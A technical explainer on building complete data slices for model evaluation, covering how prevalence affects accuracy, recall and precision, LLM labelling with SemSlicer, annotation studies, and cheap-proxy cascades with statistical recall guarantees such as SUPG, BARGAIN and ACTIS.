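| Sparse features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Sparse features | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |

These figures are probably optimistic, because each is the highest test accuracy Zhang and colleagues saw, and the neural network needed careful tuning. A team with only 250 labels could spare few of them for tuning.

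Accuracy here means the share of comments that the classifier correctly places inside or outside the slice. It says little about slice recall unless one also knows the *prevalence*, the share of the pool that are members. In the hypothetical pool, 3% of comments are members, so a classifier that rejects every comment is 97% accurate and has a slice recall of zero. In general, if a classifier's accuracy is $a$ and the prevalence is $p$,

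$$\text{slice recall}\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-a}{p}$$

because in the worst case every mistake is a missed member. With an accuracy of 85.8%, slice recall must be at least 72% if half the comments are members, but could be as low as 29% if a fifth are. If members make up less than 14.2% of the pool, it could be zero.

Zhang and colleagues report neither the prevalence nor the slice recall. They say that the slices for female and Christian identity reached high accuracy with only a few hundred labels. In the sample of Civil Comments that Yang and colleagues used, 2.9% of comments referred to women and 2.3% to Christians. At those rates, rejecting every comment would be more than 97% accurate without any labels.

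The test data may have been more balanced than that. The maximum number of labels differed from slice to slice, which would make sense if Zhang and colleagues had matched the members of each slice with an equal number of non-members. The 85.8% would then be more impressive, but slice precision would still be low in an ordinary pool. A classifier that is right about 85.8% of both members and non-members would find 257 of the 300 members in the hypothetical pool, along with 1,377 comments that don't belong, for a slice precision of 16%.

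Before relying on an accuracy figure for slice membership, a team should label a random sample of the pool to estimate the slice's prevalence, then ask for recall and precision at that prevalence.

### The opioid archive

Lawyers have the same problem on a larger scale. In an American lawsuit, each side must find the documents covered by the other side's request, which lawyers call *responsive*. In June 2026, Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave compared two commercial tools on 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry. aiR had a language model label every document, while RAL used active learning with a team of contract lawyers. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. Measured against the expert's judgments, recall was 88% for aiR and 64% for RAL.

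Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data in October 2026 and concluded that the two figures aren't comparable. The 64% includes only documents that RAL selected and the contract lawyers then accepted. The 88% includes every document that aiR selected, without any check by lawyers. The table shows the recall of each tool under both arrangements.

| Tool | Contract lawyers make the final decision | Tool makes the final decision |
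|---|---|---|
| RAL (active learning) | 64.4% | 97.2% |
| aiR (language model) | 59.5% | 87.7% |

The headline compared the top left figure with the bottom right one. Within each column, RAL has the higher recall.

Requiring the contract lawyers' approval lowers recall so much because they often disagreed with the expert. The published percentages imply that they accepted about 124 of the 1,000 sampled documents. Of these, 48 were among the expert's 73. The overlap is

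$$\frac{48}{73+124-48}=0.322$$

If the contract lawyers had to approve every document, no tool could achieve recall above 66% (48 of 73). RAL found 47 of those 48, so its measured recall of 64% is almost useless as a measure of how well it searched.

The results in the right-hand column are also hard to compare, because the two systems selected very different shares of the collection. RAL selected 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection, to reach its 97.2%. aiR's recall and its precision of 28.6% imply that it selected about 22%. By the same arithmetic, RAL's precision without the lawyers would be only about 9%, and Cormack and Grossman accept that using it this way would cost too much.

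Their main alternative is *scalable continuous active learning*, which they designed for collections with too many members for people to read. It also works down a ranking and retrains as it goes, but the batches keep growing and people label only a sample of each. If people label 40 documents from a batch of 400 and accept 10, the method estimates that the batch contains about 100 members. Adding up these estimates gives an approximate recall and precision for every possible cutoff. A convenient default is to select as many documents as there are estimated members, which makes the estimated recall and precision equal.

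Cormack and Grossman trained this method on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, less than 5% of the collection. Its results were about as good as aiR's at both of aiR's settings. At the default cutoff, its overlap with the expert was 0.361, slightly higher than that of the contract lawyers who had trained it. A classifier can outperform the people who trained it because it learns the general pattern and ignores some of their individual mistakes. Converting the documents into numbers took less than an hour, and training and scoring then took eight seconds on an ordinary computer.

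The comparison doesn't show that active learning is better than a language model. aiR had the highest overlap with the expert, 0.421, when only the documents it labelled "responsive" or "highly responsive" were counted. With only 73 responsive documents in the sample, most of these differences could be due to chance. Cormack and Grossman developed both forms of continuous active learning, so they have a stake in the result. The study also covers only one lawsuit, on a subject that probably appeared often in the language model's training data.

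Searches can be precise even when members are rare. Keeling and colleagues suggested that the tools would have been more precise if more than 7% of the documents had been responsive. Cormack and Grossman reply that searches in the 2009 legal search exercise achieved precision of 67% to 88% and recall of 69% to 87%, although typically only 0.6% of the emails were responsive.

For a slice of a few hundred members, ordinary continuous active learning is usually better because a person can read every candidate. The scalable version suits a pool such as a year of production logs, where the slice may have tens of thousands of members and the team can accept some errors. It also lets the team choose any balance between recall and precision. With aiR, the only practical choice was whether to include the documents it had labelled "marginal" or failed to process, and its output did not indicate which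 option was better.

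## Labelling every example with a language model

A language model can apply the membership rule to every example in the pool, as aiR did with the opioid documents. No search can then exclude a member by ranking it too low, so a member can be missing only if the model misjudged it. Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer to label examples this way for any criterion a user can write down.

### From a criterion to a slice

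SemSlicer first builds a prompt for the criterion and then runs it on the whole pool. For the criterion "Muslim", it works like this:

1. Turn the criterion into a yes-or-no question. SemSlicer can fill in a template ("Is the text related to Muslim?") or have a language model write a question from a longer description.
2. Refine the question. A language model suggests improvements, a person edits the wording, or both. Here a person can add the membership rule's decisions on doubtful cases.
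3. Choose eight texts from the pool as worked examples. A random choice may include no members of a rare slice, so SemSlicer can instead group the texts by embedding and take one from each group.
4. Label the worked examples. Either the cheap model that will label the pool does this, or a stronger model, called the teacher, does it more accurately.
5. If almost all the worked examples have the same label, have a language model write some that deserve the other one.
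6. Give the cheap model the question, the worked examples and one text at a time. It answers only yes or no, and every text with a yes goes into the slice.

The teacher was GPT-4 Turbo, and the cheap model was Flan-T5-XXL, an open 11-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues found that letting the model reason before answering sometimes improved accuracy, but they left this step out because it was slow. On two GPUs, SemSlicer labelled between 6 and 14 online comments per second. At that speed, it would label the hypothetical pool of 10,000 comments in 12 to 26 minutes, while a person would need about 28 hours.

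### Which steps helped

Yang and colleagues tested nine configurations on 26 slices that already had labels. The slices came from four datasets: HateCheck, Civil Comments, Amazon product reviews, and a small set of hotel reviews called AdaTest. They compared each constructed slice with the labelled one using *F1*, which combines slice precision $P$ and slice recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a slice with perfect precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%. The costs in the table are for one slice of 6,000 comments.

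| Question | Worked examples | Average F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | None | 63.0% | $0.26 |
| Written by a model | None | 62.6% | $0.26 |
| Template, refined by a model | None | 58.2% | $0.26 |
| Refined by a person and a model | None | 71.9% | $8.13 |
| Template | Random, labelled by the cheap model | 69.9% | $1.68 |
| Template | Varied, labelled by the cheap model | 69.7% | $1.68 |
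| Template | Varied, labelled by the teacher | 71.6% | $1.69 |
| Template | Varied and invented, labelled by the teacher | 68.9% | $1.70 |
| Refined by a person and a model | Varied, labelled by the teacher | 75.9% | $9.56 |

Worked examples raised the average by about 7 percentage points. Having a person work on the question added 9 points without worked examples and 4 points with them. Choosing varied texts made no difference, the teacher's labels added 2 points, and invented texts lowered the score. The smaller differences may be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues ran one configuration five times, F1 varied by up to 14 points for a single slice and up to 3.5 points for the average over seven slices.

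Automatic rewriting sometimes made a good question much worse. For hotel reviews about price, the template question scored 96% and a model's revision of it scored 24%. For HateCheck sentences about immigrants, the score fell from 80% to 22%, while a question edited by a person scored 95%. Someone should therefore read the question and try it on a few texts before running it on the whole pool. One of SemSlicer's creators did the editing in these tests, so other users may gain less from it.

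Yang and colleagues estimate that crowdworkers would charge $432 to label the same 6,000 comments, about 45 times the cost of the most expensive configuration.

### What F1 leaves out

The configuration with the highest average scored 89% on HateCheck, 85% on the hotel reviews, 74% on Amazon and 59% on Civil Comments. It scored only 11% for comments about men in Civil Comments.

HateCheck's purpose-written sentences are easier to label, but its slices also make up a much larger share of the pool, which alone can produce a big difference in F1. Suppose a model has a slice recall of 90% and wrongly accepts 2% of non-members. If 13% of the pool are members, as in HateCheck's Muslim slice, precision is 87% and F1 is 89%. If only 1.2% are members, as in the Muslim slice of Civil Comments, the same model still has 90% recall, but its precision falls to 35% and its F1 to 51%.

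Yang and colleagues report F1 but not slice recall, which someone building a complete slice needs to know. A slice with an F1 of 75.9% could contain every example of the concept at 61% precision, or it could have perfect precision and contain only 61% of the examples. Yang and colleagues mainly blame low precision for the poor results on Civil Comments, so slice recall there may be much higher than F1.

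Some of the low precision may also come from errors in the crowdworkers' labels that they used for comparison. They read 40 comments that SemSlicer had put in the slices for men, women, gay people and Christians but that the crowdworkers' labels excluded, and argue that 24 belonged there. The crowdworkers had missed indirect references, such as "Pride" for gay people and "scripture" for Christians.

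The 24 comments could also reflect two different membership rules. The crowdworkers marked the identities a comment referred to, while SemSlicer's question was whether the text was *related to* the group. A comment about a church is related to Christianity even if it does not refer to Christians. Yang and colleagues also knew that their tool had accepted all 40.

Even if they are right about the 24, slice recall remains uncertain. Suppose crowdworkers marked 100 members, and SemSlicer returned 60 of them along with 140 other comments. Measured against the crowdworkers' labels, its precision is 30% and its recall is 60%. If 60% of the other comments, or 84, also belong in the slice, precision rises to 72%. The slice then has at least 184 members, of which SemSlicer found 144. Its recall is 78% if there are no others, and lower if the crowdworkers and SemSlicer both missed some. Yang and colleagues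 did not inspect the comments that both had rejected.

### Finding slices that are really weak

An imperfect slice may still be good enough to show that a model has a problem. To test this, Yang and colleagues used the best configuration that needed no human work and compared a toxicity, hate speech or sentiment model's accuracy on each slice with its accuracy on the whole dataset. They called a slice weak if accuracy was significantly lower by Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce such a difference.

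Seven of the 26 labelled slices were weak, and SemSlicer's versions of all seven were weak too. SemSlicer also raised one false alarm, the HateCheck slice "gay". The table shows these eight slices, with performance gaps measured against the whole dataset.

| Slice | Gap on the labelled slice | Gap on SemSlicer's slice | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, "trans" | 16.1 points | 16.7 points | 95% |
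| HateCheck, "disabled" | 22.1 | 20.7 | 67% |
| Civil Comments, "female" | 6.2 | 4.1 | 43% |
| Civil Comments, "homosexual" | 10.7 | 5.7 | 41% |
| Civil Comments, "muslim" | 6.2 | 5.0 | 73% |
| Civil Comments, "black" | 18.5 | 14.5 | 69% |
| Civil Comments, "white" | 12.1 | 15.4 | 79% |
| HateCheck, "gay" (false alarm) | −1.2 | 5.6 | 70% |

SemSlicer detected weaknesses even where F1 was just over 40%, but it estimated their size less reliably. For "homosexual", it found a gap about half the size of the gap in the labelled slice. But that slice has only about 30 comments, so its own gap is uncertain.

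In the false alarm, the model was right on 70.6% of the labelled "gay" slice but only 63.8% of SemSlicer's version. One likely explanation is that SemSlicer also accepted the sentences about trans people, on which the model really is weak. A slice containing all the sentences from both groups would have an F1 of 70% and an accuracy of 63%, very close to the reported figures. That slice would have perfect recall, so all of its error would come from examples that do not belong in it.

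Finding all seven weak slices is encouraging, but a method that detects only 65% of weak slices would do equally well about one time in 20. The seven also come from just two datasets and concern groups of people, which a short name identifies fairly clearly. The test gives little evidence of how well the method handles criteria such as sarcasm, or comments that refer to Muslims without naming them.

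### From "gender" to "power imbalance"

Yang and colleagues also tried SemSlicer with one researcher studying which people's moral judgements language models agree with. The researcher had found that models agreed more with Western, White, college-educated and younger people, and wanted to know which kinds of text this applied to.

SemSlicer built six slices, including one for "gender". Many texts in that slice were included only because they contained words like "he" or "she". They fit the criterion, but the researcher realised that the texts of interest were those about an imbalance of power between men and women. Yang and colleagues ran SemSlicer again for "power imbalance" and for its gender-related and age-related forms, which took seven minutes. The researcher agreed with most of the new examples, and one about a mother-in-law revealed an imbalance that had not been obvious at first.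 On texts about age and power, the model agreed most with millennials and much less with people over 40, a pattern that did not appear in the dataset as a whole.

Fast labelling made it practical to fix a criterion that turned out to be wrong. But the researcher could see the agreement scores while deciding what to change, so the result about age is a hypothesis to test on other texts. Nobody checked how many texts about power imbalance the new slices had missed.

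### How well newer models label

Flan-T5 and GPT-4 Turbo are long out of date, but Preply, an online language school, has published some of the clearest recent figures on recall. Its paper *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) tests how well models mark which of 34 grammar concepts learners attempted in lesson transcripts. Two people independently labelled the 689 test utterances, and a third settled their disagreements.

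| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with detailed instructions | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with detailed instructions | 88% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, trained for this task | 92% | 94% |

Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol cut the share of missed concepts from 24% to 10%. The tiny Qwen model did even better after training on about 187,000 utterances that GPT-5.4 had labelled or written. That is too much preparation for a single slice, but it could be worthwhile for a team that applies the same rule to production logs every month.

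These averages mostly reflect common concepts. The Qwen model found 85% of all cases on a stricter measure, which also requires it to quote the right words and judge whether the learner used them correctly. For the nine concepts that were rarest in the original training data, it found only 72% on average by the same measure.

The same pattern appears with photographs. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, asked Qwen3-VL whether each picture contained a given object. On the 80 everyday objects in COCO, average recall was 90% and precision 77%. On Objects365, which includes many less common objects, recall was 76% and precision 37%. Mistakes in the human labels, which are more common in Objects365, may explain part of the shortfall. Ambiguous names also caused errors, such as "marker", which means a pen in Objects365,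 and "tie", which means a necktie.

Xie and colleagues then improved the process by having the model first pick likely objects from lists and then answer a yes-or-no question about each one, with a clearer description of what the object's name meant. On Objects365, F1 rose from 50% to 59% but recall fell from 76% to 66%, so someone choosing between the two methods by F1 would pick the one that misses more members.

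Errors in older labels can make models look worse than they are. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 pictures from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and allowed several labels per picture. GPT-4o's measured accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. Annotators then rechecked the pictures where GPT-4o still disagreed with the new labels, without knowing the source of each suggested label. For about half of the disputed pictures with a single label, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

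Results on conversations and transcripts vary widely. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, found that a language model's labels matched people's more than 85% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.8. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) gave models the harder task of reading long records of AI agents at work and looking for flaws in the tests the agents were taking, such as a broken tool or an answer left where the agent could find it. The models missed some flaws, and their performance varied a lot with the test, the type of flaw and the model used. The human graders could see the models' findings, so their grades were not fully independent. But the models also found some flaws that the graders would have struggled to notice unaided.

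### Where models still go wrong

Models are more likely to miss an example when its text only implies the concept. On Bengali social media posts, the models tested in *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) missed on average 80% of the 46 posts that people had marked as hateful and 75% of the 35 they had marked as sarcastic. These samples are small, and results in English may be better. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) asked three open models to sort evaluative language into fine categories. One model's labels were usually right (85% precision), but it missed most of what people had found (22% recall). In the hypothetical pool, models would mostly miss comments among the 40 that refer to Muslims without naming them.

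Precision is also lower for rare concepts. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for fake references in papers. If 2% of references were fake, only about 16% of those flagged by the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be fake.

Labels also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* found that rewording a definition while keeping its meaning changed 1.4% to 22.2% of labels, depending on the concept and the model. Hate speech labels changed least, at 1.4% to 2.2%, or roughly 8 to 13 of 600 comments. But no model labelled more than 20 of those comments as hate speech under any definition, so even a few changed labels could noticeably alter the slice. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also found that equivalent prompts gave different labels, especially on questions of interpretation.

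Putting many texts into one request can make the labels less reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 received up to 50 texts per request, and it often gave a whole batch the same label when the definition of fake news required facts that the texts did not contain. On a second run with the same prompt, all 50 labels in one batch changed from "indeterminate" to "exclude". Sending one text per request costs more, but it prevents a whole batch from changing together.

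*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 64 versions of its prompts and found that explicit classification rules raised agreement with people more than any other prompt feature, though only by about 3 percentage points. Texts whose labels changed between prompts were often ambiguous to people too. A team can therefore run two wordings of its question and have a person read the texts where the answers differ.

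### What people add

People can find out whether an error comes from the model or the rule by reading examples where the model and the human labels disagree. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, used Llama 3.3 70B to sort news reports about political violence in Pakistan. For government attacks on civilians, precision was 85% and recall 46%. To diagnose gaps like this one, they read five to ten examples of each common disagreement and decided whether the model had broken a clear rule, the rule was unclear, the human label was wrong, or the case raised a question the concept's definition did not settle. They rewrote a rule only if the same defect appeared in most of the examples, and then tested the new wording on fresh documents. The targeted errors became less common with both rulebooks they tried.

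One of those rulebooks, on how politicians claim credit for the results of European summits, shows how much a written rule can leave out. The original coders, who had trained and discussed cases together, reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other people who had only the published rules reached about 0.43. A language model also has only the written rules it is given, so the team must put every decision it has made about doubtful cases into the prompt.

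Human annotators also miss examples. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), an expert reread texts on which a model and the original annotators had disagreed. Measured against the expert's labels, the annotators' precision was above 90% for eight of nine labels, but their recall was often around 50%. For example, they missed an Italian sentence complaining that something did not look vegetarian, which the model correctly labelled as a clue that the speaker was vegetarian. Since the expert read only disputed texts, the annotators' recall over the whole collection was probably higher.

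*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) summarises research showing that people who see a model's label before choosing their own become more confident but no faster, and tend to accept it. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* therefore saw the model's answer only after giving their own.

A human-labelled sample also helps a team choose a model. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) estimates how often relying on a language model's labels would lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. The risk was between 31% and 50%, depending on the model. Choosing the best model for each question on a human-labelled sample made the risk about 4 percentage points lower than always using GPT-4o. Using 1,000 human labels and no model reduced it to about 20%. That option is less attractive for a rare slice, because 1,000 random comments from the hypothetical pool would include only about 30 members.

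Many teams review only the examples that the model accepted. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots' answers, did this and acknowledges that the classifier's recall is therefore unknown. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) looked for posts in which AI agents revealed something about their owners. People confirmed 463 of the 600 flagged posts they read, a precision of 77%. They also read 361 randomly chosen posts that the model rejected, to see whether it had missed any.

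## Using a cheap model first and a strong model for doubtful cases

Labelling every example with a strong language model is affordable for a test set, but a month of production logs may contain millions of examples. A *cascade* lowers the cost by running a cheap model on every example and a strong one only on the doubtful cases. The cheap model is a *proxy* that predicts whether the *reference labeller* would include an example in the slice. The reference labeller, which database papers call the oracle, can be a strong model or a person, and its labels are trusted but expensive.

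### Two thresholds

The proxy gives each example a score between 0 and 1, often the probability it assigns to the answer "yes". Examples that score at or above an upper threshold go straight into the slice, and examples below a lower threshold stay out. The reference labeller decides the ones in between. In the hypothetical pool of 10,000 comments, the scores might look like this:

| Proxy score | Comments | Members among them |
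|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 200 | 190 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 800 | 35 |
| 0.02 to 0.1 | 1,800 | 12 |
| Below 0.02 | 7,000 | 3 |

If the lower threshold is $l$ and the upper threshold is $u$, then

$$\text{slice recall}=\frac{M_l}{M}\qquad\text{slice precision}=\frac{M_l}{M_l+F_u}\qquad\text{share sent on}=\frac{n_{l,u}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the pool, $M$ is the number of members in it, and $M_l$ is the number of members that score at least $l$. $F_u$ is the number of non-members that score at least $u$, and $n_{l,u}$ is the number of examples between the thresholds. The formulas treat the reference labeller's answers as correct. The table shows the results for several pairs of thresholds.

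| Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Slice recall | Slice precision | Share sent on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 95% | 97% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 95% | 66% | 8% |
| 0.1 | None | 95% | 100% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 83% | 96% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 99% | 97% | 28% |

Moving the upper threshold never changes slice recall, because members above it enter the slice automatically and members just below it enter when the reference labeller accepts them. The cascade loses only members that score below the lower threshold, so someone building a complete slice should set that threshold most carefully.

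For a rare concept, the upper threshold may not be worth using. In this example, automatic acceptance saves the reference labeller from checking 200 of 1,200 comments, but it lets in 10 that don't belong. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) describes the alternative of choosing a cutoff that meets the recall target and having the reference labeller check every record above it.

### Choosing the thresholds from a sample

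The team can't know the last column of the first table in advance, so it has the reference labeller judge a sample and sets the thresholds from that. The obvious method, picking the highest lower threshold that keeps 95% of the concept's members in the sample, is unreliable because a threshold can easily look better on a sample than it really is. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2020) found that an earlier system that worked this way reached a 90% recall target only about half the time.

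They proposed that users state both a recall target $\gamma$ and an acceptable probability of failure $\delta$, the *error budget*. The method must then satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{slice recall}\ge\gamma]\ge 1-\delta$$

The probability refers to the random choice of sample. With a 95% target and a 5% allowed chance of failure, a team that repeated the whole procedure many times would miss the target in at most one run out of 20. The guarantee doesn't limit how far below the target those runs could fall.

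When members are rare, such a guarantee requires many labels. Suppose the team fixes one threshold in advance and every member in its random sample scores above it. If the threshold's true recall were 95%, this would happen 4.8% of the time in a sample with 59 members, so the team needs at least 59 to keep the probability within 5%. In the hypothetical pool, finding 59 members means labelling about 2,000 comments, and the team would need to label more if any sampled member scored below the threshold.

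### From SUPG to BARGAIN

Kang and colleagues designed their method, SUPG, partly for biologists with nine months of video of flowering bushes. The biologists wanted to find at least 90% of the frames with hummingbirds, which appeared in fewer than one frame in a thousand. SUPG returns every item that scores above a single threshold, plus any members it found in the sample.

It first finds the highest threshold that reaches the target on the sample. It then calculates how much chance could have flattered that threshold, and raises the target to compensate:

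$$\gamma'=\frac{m_1+c\,s_1/\sqrt n}{(m_1+c\,s_1/\sqrt n)+(m_2-c\,s_2/\sqrt n)},\qquad c=\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}$$

Here $n$ is the sample size, $m_1$ is the share of the sample that are members above the threshold, and $m_2$ is the share that are members below it. Their standard deviations are $s_1$ and $s_2$. Suppose a random sample of 4,000 comments contains 120 members and the team wants 90% recall with a 5% budget. The first threshold keeps 108 of the 120. The raised target is 98%, so SUPG lowers the threshold until it keeps 118. With a sample of 2,000 comments containing 60 members, the raised target would exceed 100%, and only returning the whole pool would satisfy it.

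SUPG favours examples with high proxy scores in order to find more members for the same number of labels. It samples mostly in proportion to the square root of the score, so a comment scoring 0.81 is about three times as likely to enter the sample as one scoring 0.09. To correct for this, SUPG gives the first comment about a third of the second's weight. It also draws a tenth of the sample uniformly in case the proxy is poor.

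The calculation relies on a normal approximation, which becomes accurate only as the sample grows. Kang and colleagues found that it worked with more than 100 labels. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) later reported cases where SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time with a 10% budget.

*Semantic Operators* (2024) extended the idea to two thresholds in LOTUS, a system that filters data by a condition written in plain language. LOTUS sets both thresholds from one sample and splits the error budget equally between recall and precision. By default, the target is 90% and the error budget is 20%.

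*ScaleDoc* (2025) replaces the small language model that LOTUS uses as its proxy with a small neural network, which needs less compute and is trained for each criterion on stored embeddings. To set the thresholds, it divides the range of scores into bins and labels some examples from each. It smooths the results to estimate how the scores of members and non-members are distributed, then picks the thresholds that reach a target F1 with the fewest calls to the reference model. It reduced those calls by up to 85%.

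Zeighami and colleagues returned to a single threshold for their method, BARGAIN, and replaced the normal approximation with a test based on betting. A simple version starts with a stake of 1 and considers the sampled members one at a time. If the recall target is 90%, each member above the threshold raises the stake by 5.6% and each member below it halves the stake. These gains and losses cancel out on average when true recall is 90%, and the stake shrinks on average when recall is lower. In either case, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a stake of 20 is enough to accept the threshold with a 5% error budget, even if the sample is small. Reaching 20 takes 56 members if none fall below the threshold, and about 13 more for each one that does. BARGAIN also adjusts the size of its bets to how much the earlier results varied.

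BARGAIN tests thresholds in order, starting with the safest, and stops at the first one that fails. It can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one passes its test, so the risk of this stays at 5% no matter how many thresholds there are.

Zeighami and colleagues prove that when a pool has few members, no method can guarantee a recall target and also keep precision high. Suppose the hypothetical pool had only 30 members, so that 95% recall allowed a single miss. To be 95% sure that the rejected comments didn't contain two members, the team would need to label a random 78% of them and find none. BARGAIN therefore offers a weaker guarantee for recall, which should hold for realistic data but not in the worst case.

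### An audit of the guarantees

*ACTIS* (Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cascades meet these guarantees. It combined 23 filtering tasks with different proxies to make 42 benchmarks. The pools ranged from 1,000 to 973,085 examples, and the share that were members ranged from 0.1% to 87%. In most benchmarks, the reference labeller was GPT-5.6 Terra and the proxy was either GPT-5.6 Luna or the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers ran each method 1,000 times per benchmark with fresh samples, and called it unsound if it missed its target significantly more often than the error budget allowed.

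With a 95% target and a 5% budget, LOTUS was unsound on 38 of the 42 benchmarks (90.5%) and ScaleDoc on 27 (64.3%). LOTUS fell short of the target by as much as 76 percentage points, and ScaleDoc by as much as 86. Many of ScaleDoc's failures were slight, since its median F1 was 94.5%. LOTUS typically failed by a wide margin, with a median of 60% for the lower of its precision and recall. The audit counted a LOTUS run as a failure if either precision or recall missed the target, so these figures don't show how often LOTUS missed members and how often it included examples that didn't belong.

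In tests by Marchant and colleagues, neither BARGAIN nor their own method, ACTIS, was unsound on any benchmark at any target or budget. The audit used a two-threshold extension of BARGAIN that its creators released as code in June 2026, not the method in their paper.

Marchant and colleagues looked for likely causes in the papers and code, but didn't measure how much each contributed. Some were omissions. When LOTUS checks precision, its code leaves out the weights that should correct for favouring high-scoring examples. ScaleDoc's code doesn't use the error budget, so asking for a 1% risk of failure instead of 10% changes nothing.

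Another cause is testing many thresholds, which creates the same risk of false alarms as testing many candidate slices. LOTUS doesn't fully correct for this when it sets the lower threshold, and ScaleDoc doesn't correct for it at all. ACTIS considers 50 lower thresholds and 500 upper ones, or 25,000 pairs. With an allowed error probability of 5%, a Bonferroni correction would leave 0.0002% for each pair, and almost no pair would pass.

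ACTIS instead sets the lower threshold first, using half of the budget. It starts at the lowest score in the pool, where recall is 100%, and moves up until a threshold fails the recall test. Recall can only fall as the threshold rises, so every threshold above the first unsafe one is also unsafe. ACTIS then starts with no automatic acceptance and moves the upper threshold down until a threshold fails the precision test. It divides the other half of the budget by 50, because the result depends on which of the 50 lower thresholds it chose.

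Normal approximations are unreliable when the sample contains few members or few errors. If the five highest-scoring examples in LOTUS's sample are all members, the estimated variation is zero, and LOTUS treats a precision of 100% as certain. But a true precision of 80% would still produce five members out of five about a third of the time. ACTIS samples more heavily where members and informative mistakes are likely. It also adds three safeguards: a single example can't be enough to pass a threshold, the results must vary by a minimum amount, and an exact binomial test must confirm the result. Without these safeguards, ACTIS was unsound on three of the 42 benchmarks at the 95% target, with a failure rate of up to 23%.

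The risk also rises if a team applies an ordinary 5% test after every new batch of labels and stops when it passes, because a bad threshold will eventually pass. Marchant and colleagues say SUPG-IT, a version of LOTUS for data that arrives in batches, has this problem, although they did not include it in the audit. ACTIS uses tests that allow any number of looks at the data, including a version of the betting test. It labels 100 examples at a time and stops when another batch would probably cost more than it saved. *Towards Online Adaptive LLM-based Semantic Filtering* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OASIS, a system that stops sampling once its thresholds are stable. This could be misleading for a rare concept, since the thresholds might also stay the same because the new batches contained no members.

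ACTIS's default version relies on an approximation for large samples, so the evidence that its safeguards are sufficient is experimental. Marchant and colleagues also provide a version that uses uniform sampling and the betting test, and has a strict guarantee for any sample size. The difference matters most when members are very rare. In a search for hummingbirds among 50,000 photographs, about 50 of which showed them, the strict version and BARGAIN both sent every photograph to the reference labeller, while the default version sent 19.6%.

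The table shows the share of examples sent to the strong model for some of the benchmarks with few members. This share includes the examples labelled to set the thresholds. The "best possible" column gives the smallest share that would meet both targets if someone already knew all the reference labels.

| Task | Proxy | Members | Best possible | ACTIS | BARGAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbirds in photographs | ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 19.6% | 100% |
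| Employment relationships in text | SpanBERT | 2.4% | 6.5% | 32.1% | 51.3% |
| Reviews | GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.9% | 10.2% | 32.8% | 65.3% |
| Reviews | Llama-3.2-1B | 5.9% | 89.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| One question about PubMed texts | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Marchant and colleagues put the combined cost of both models for the 10,000 reviews at $1.60 with ACTIS and $2.50 with BARGAIN. Those figures imply that labelling every review with GPT-5.6 Terra would cost about $2.80. A team with one slice and a pool of this size may as well label everything and avoid the risk of a bad threshold. A cascade becomes worthwhile with millions of examples or many slices.

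### A weak proxy or bad thresholds

A cascade may save little because its proxy can't separate members from non-members, or because it uses a good proxy too cautiously. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures these two problems separately. *Cascadeability* is the largest share of examples that the proxy could decide alone, with the best possible thresholds, while the cascade still met an accuracy target. Calculating it requires reference labels for the whole pool, so it is useful for studying cascades but not for running them. The *realization gap* is the difference between cascadeability and the share that the proxy actually decided.

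Hou and colleagues ran four systems on 10 tasks with 254,369 records in total, aiming for 95% accuracy. LOTUS and BARGAIN had almost the same cascadeability, but with Qwen models the proxy decided 83% of the examples on average in LOTUS and only 49% in BARGAIN. Part of this difference may come from how they adapted BARGAIN to two thresholds. They made the thresholds symmetrical, so rejecting examples below 0.1 required accepting those above 0.9.

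ScaleDoc had both problems on different tasks. When judging whether a film's protagonist made a critical decision based on false information, its proxy could have classified few of the screenplays alone, even with ideal thresholds. It could have classified most of the government reports alone, but ScaleDoc's thresholds let it classify only 19%. A better proxy would help with the screenplays, and better use of the sample would help with the government reports.

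The proxies were often overconfident. When a small language model gave examples a certain probability of being members, the share that were members was often lower. A team therefore can't assume that a threshold of 0.95 will make it 95% sure, and a threshold that works for one criterion may fail for another. If the team monitors a slice over time, thresholds that met the target on March's logs may also miss it on April's.

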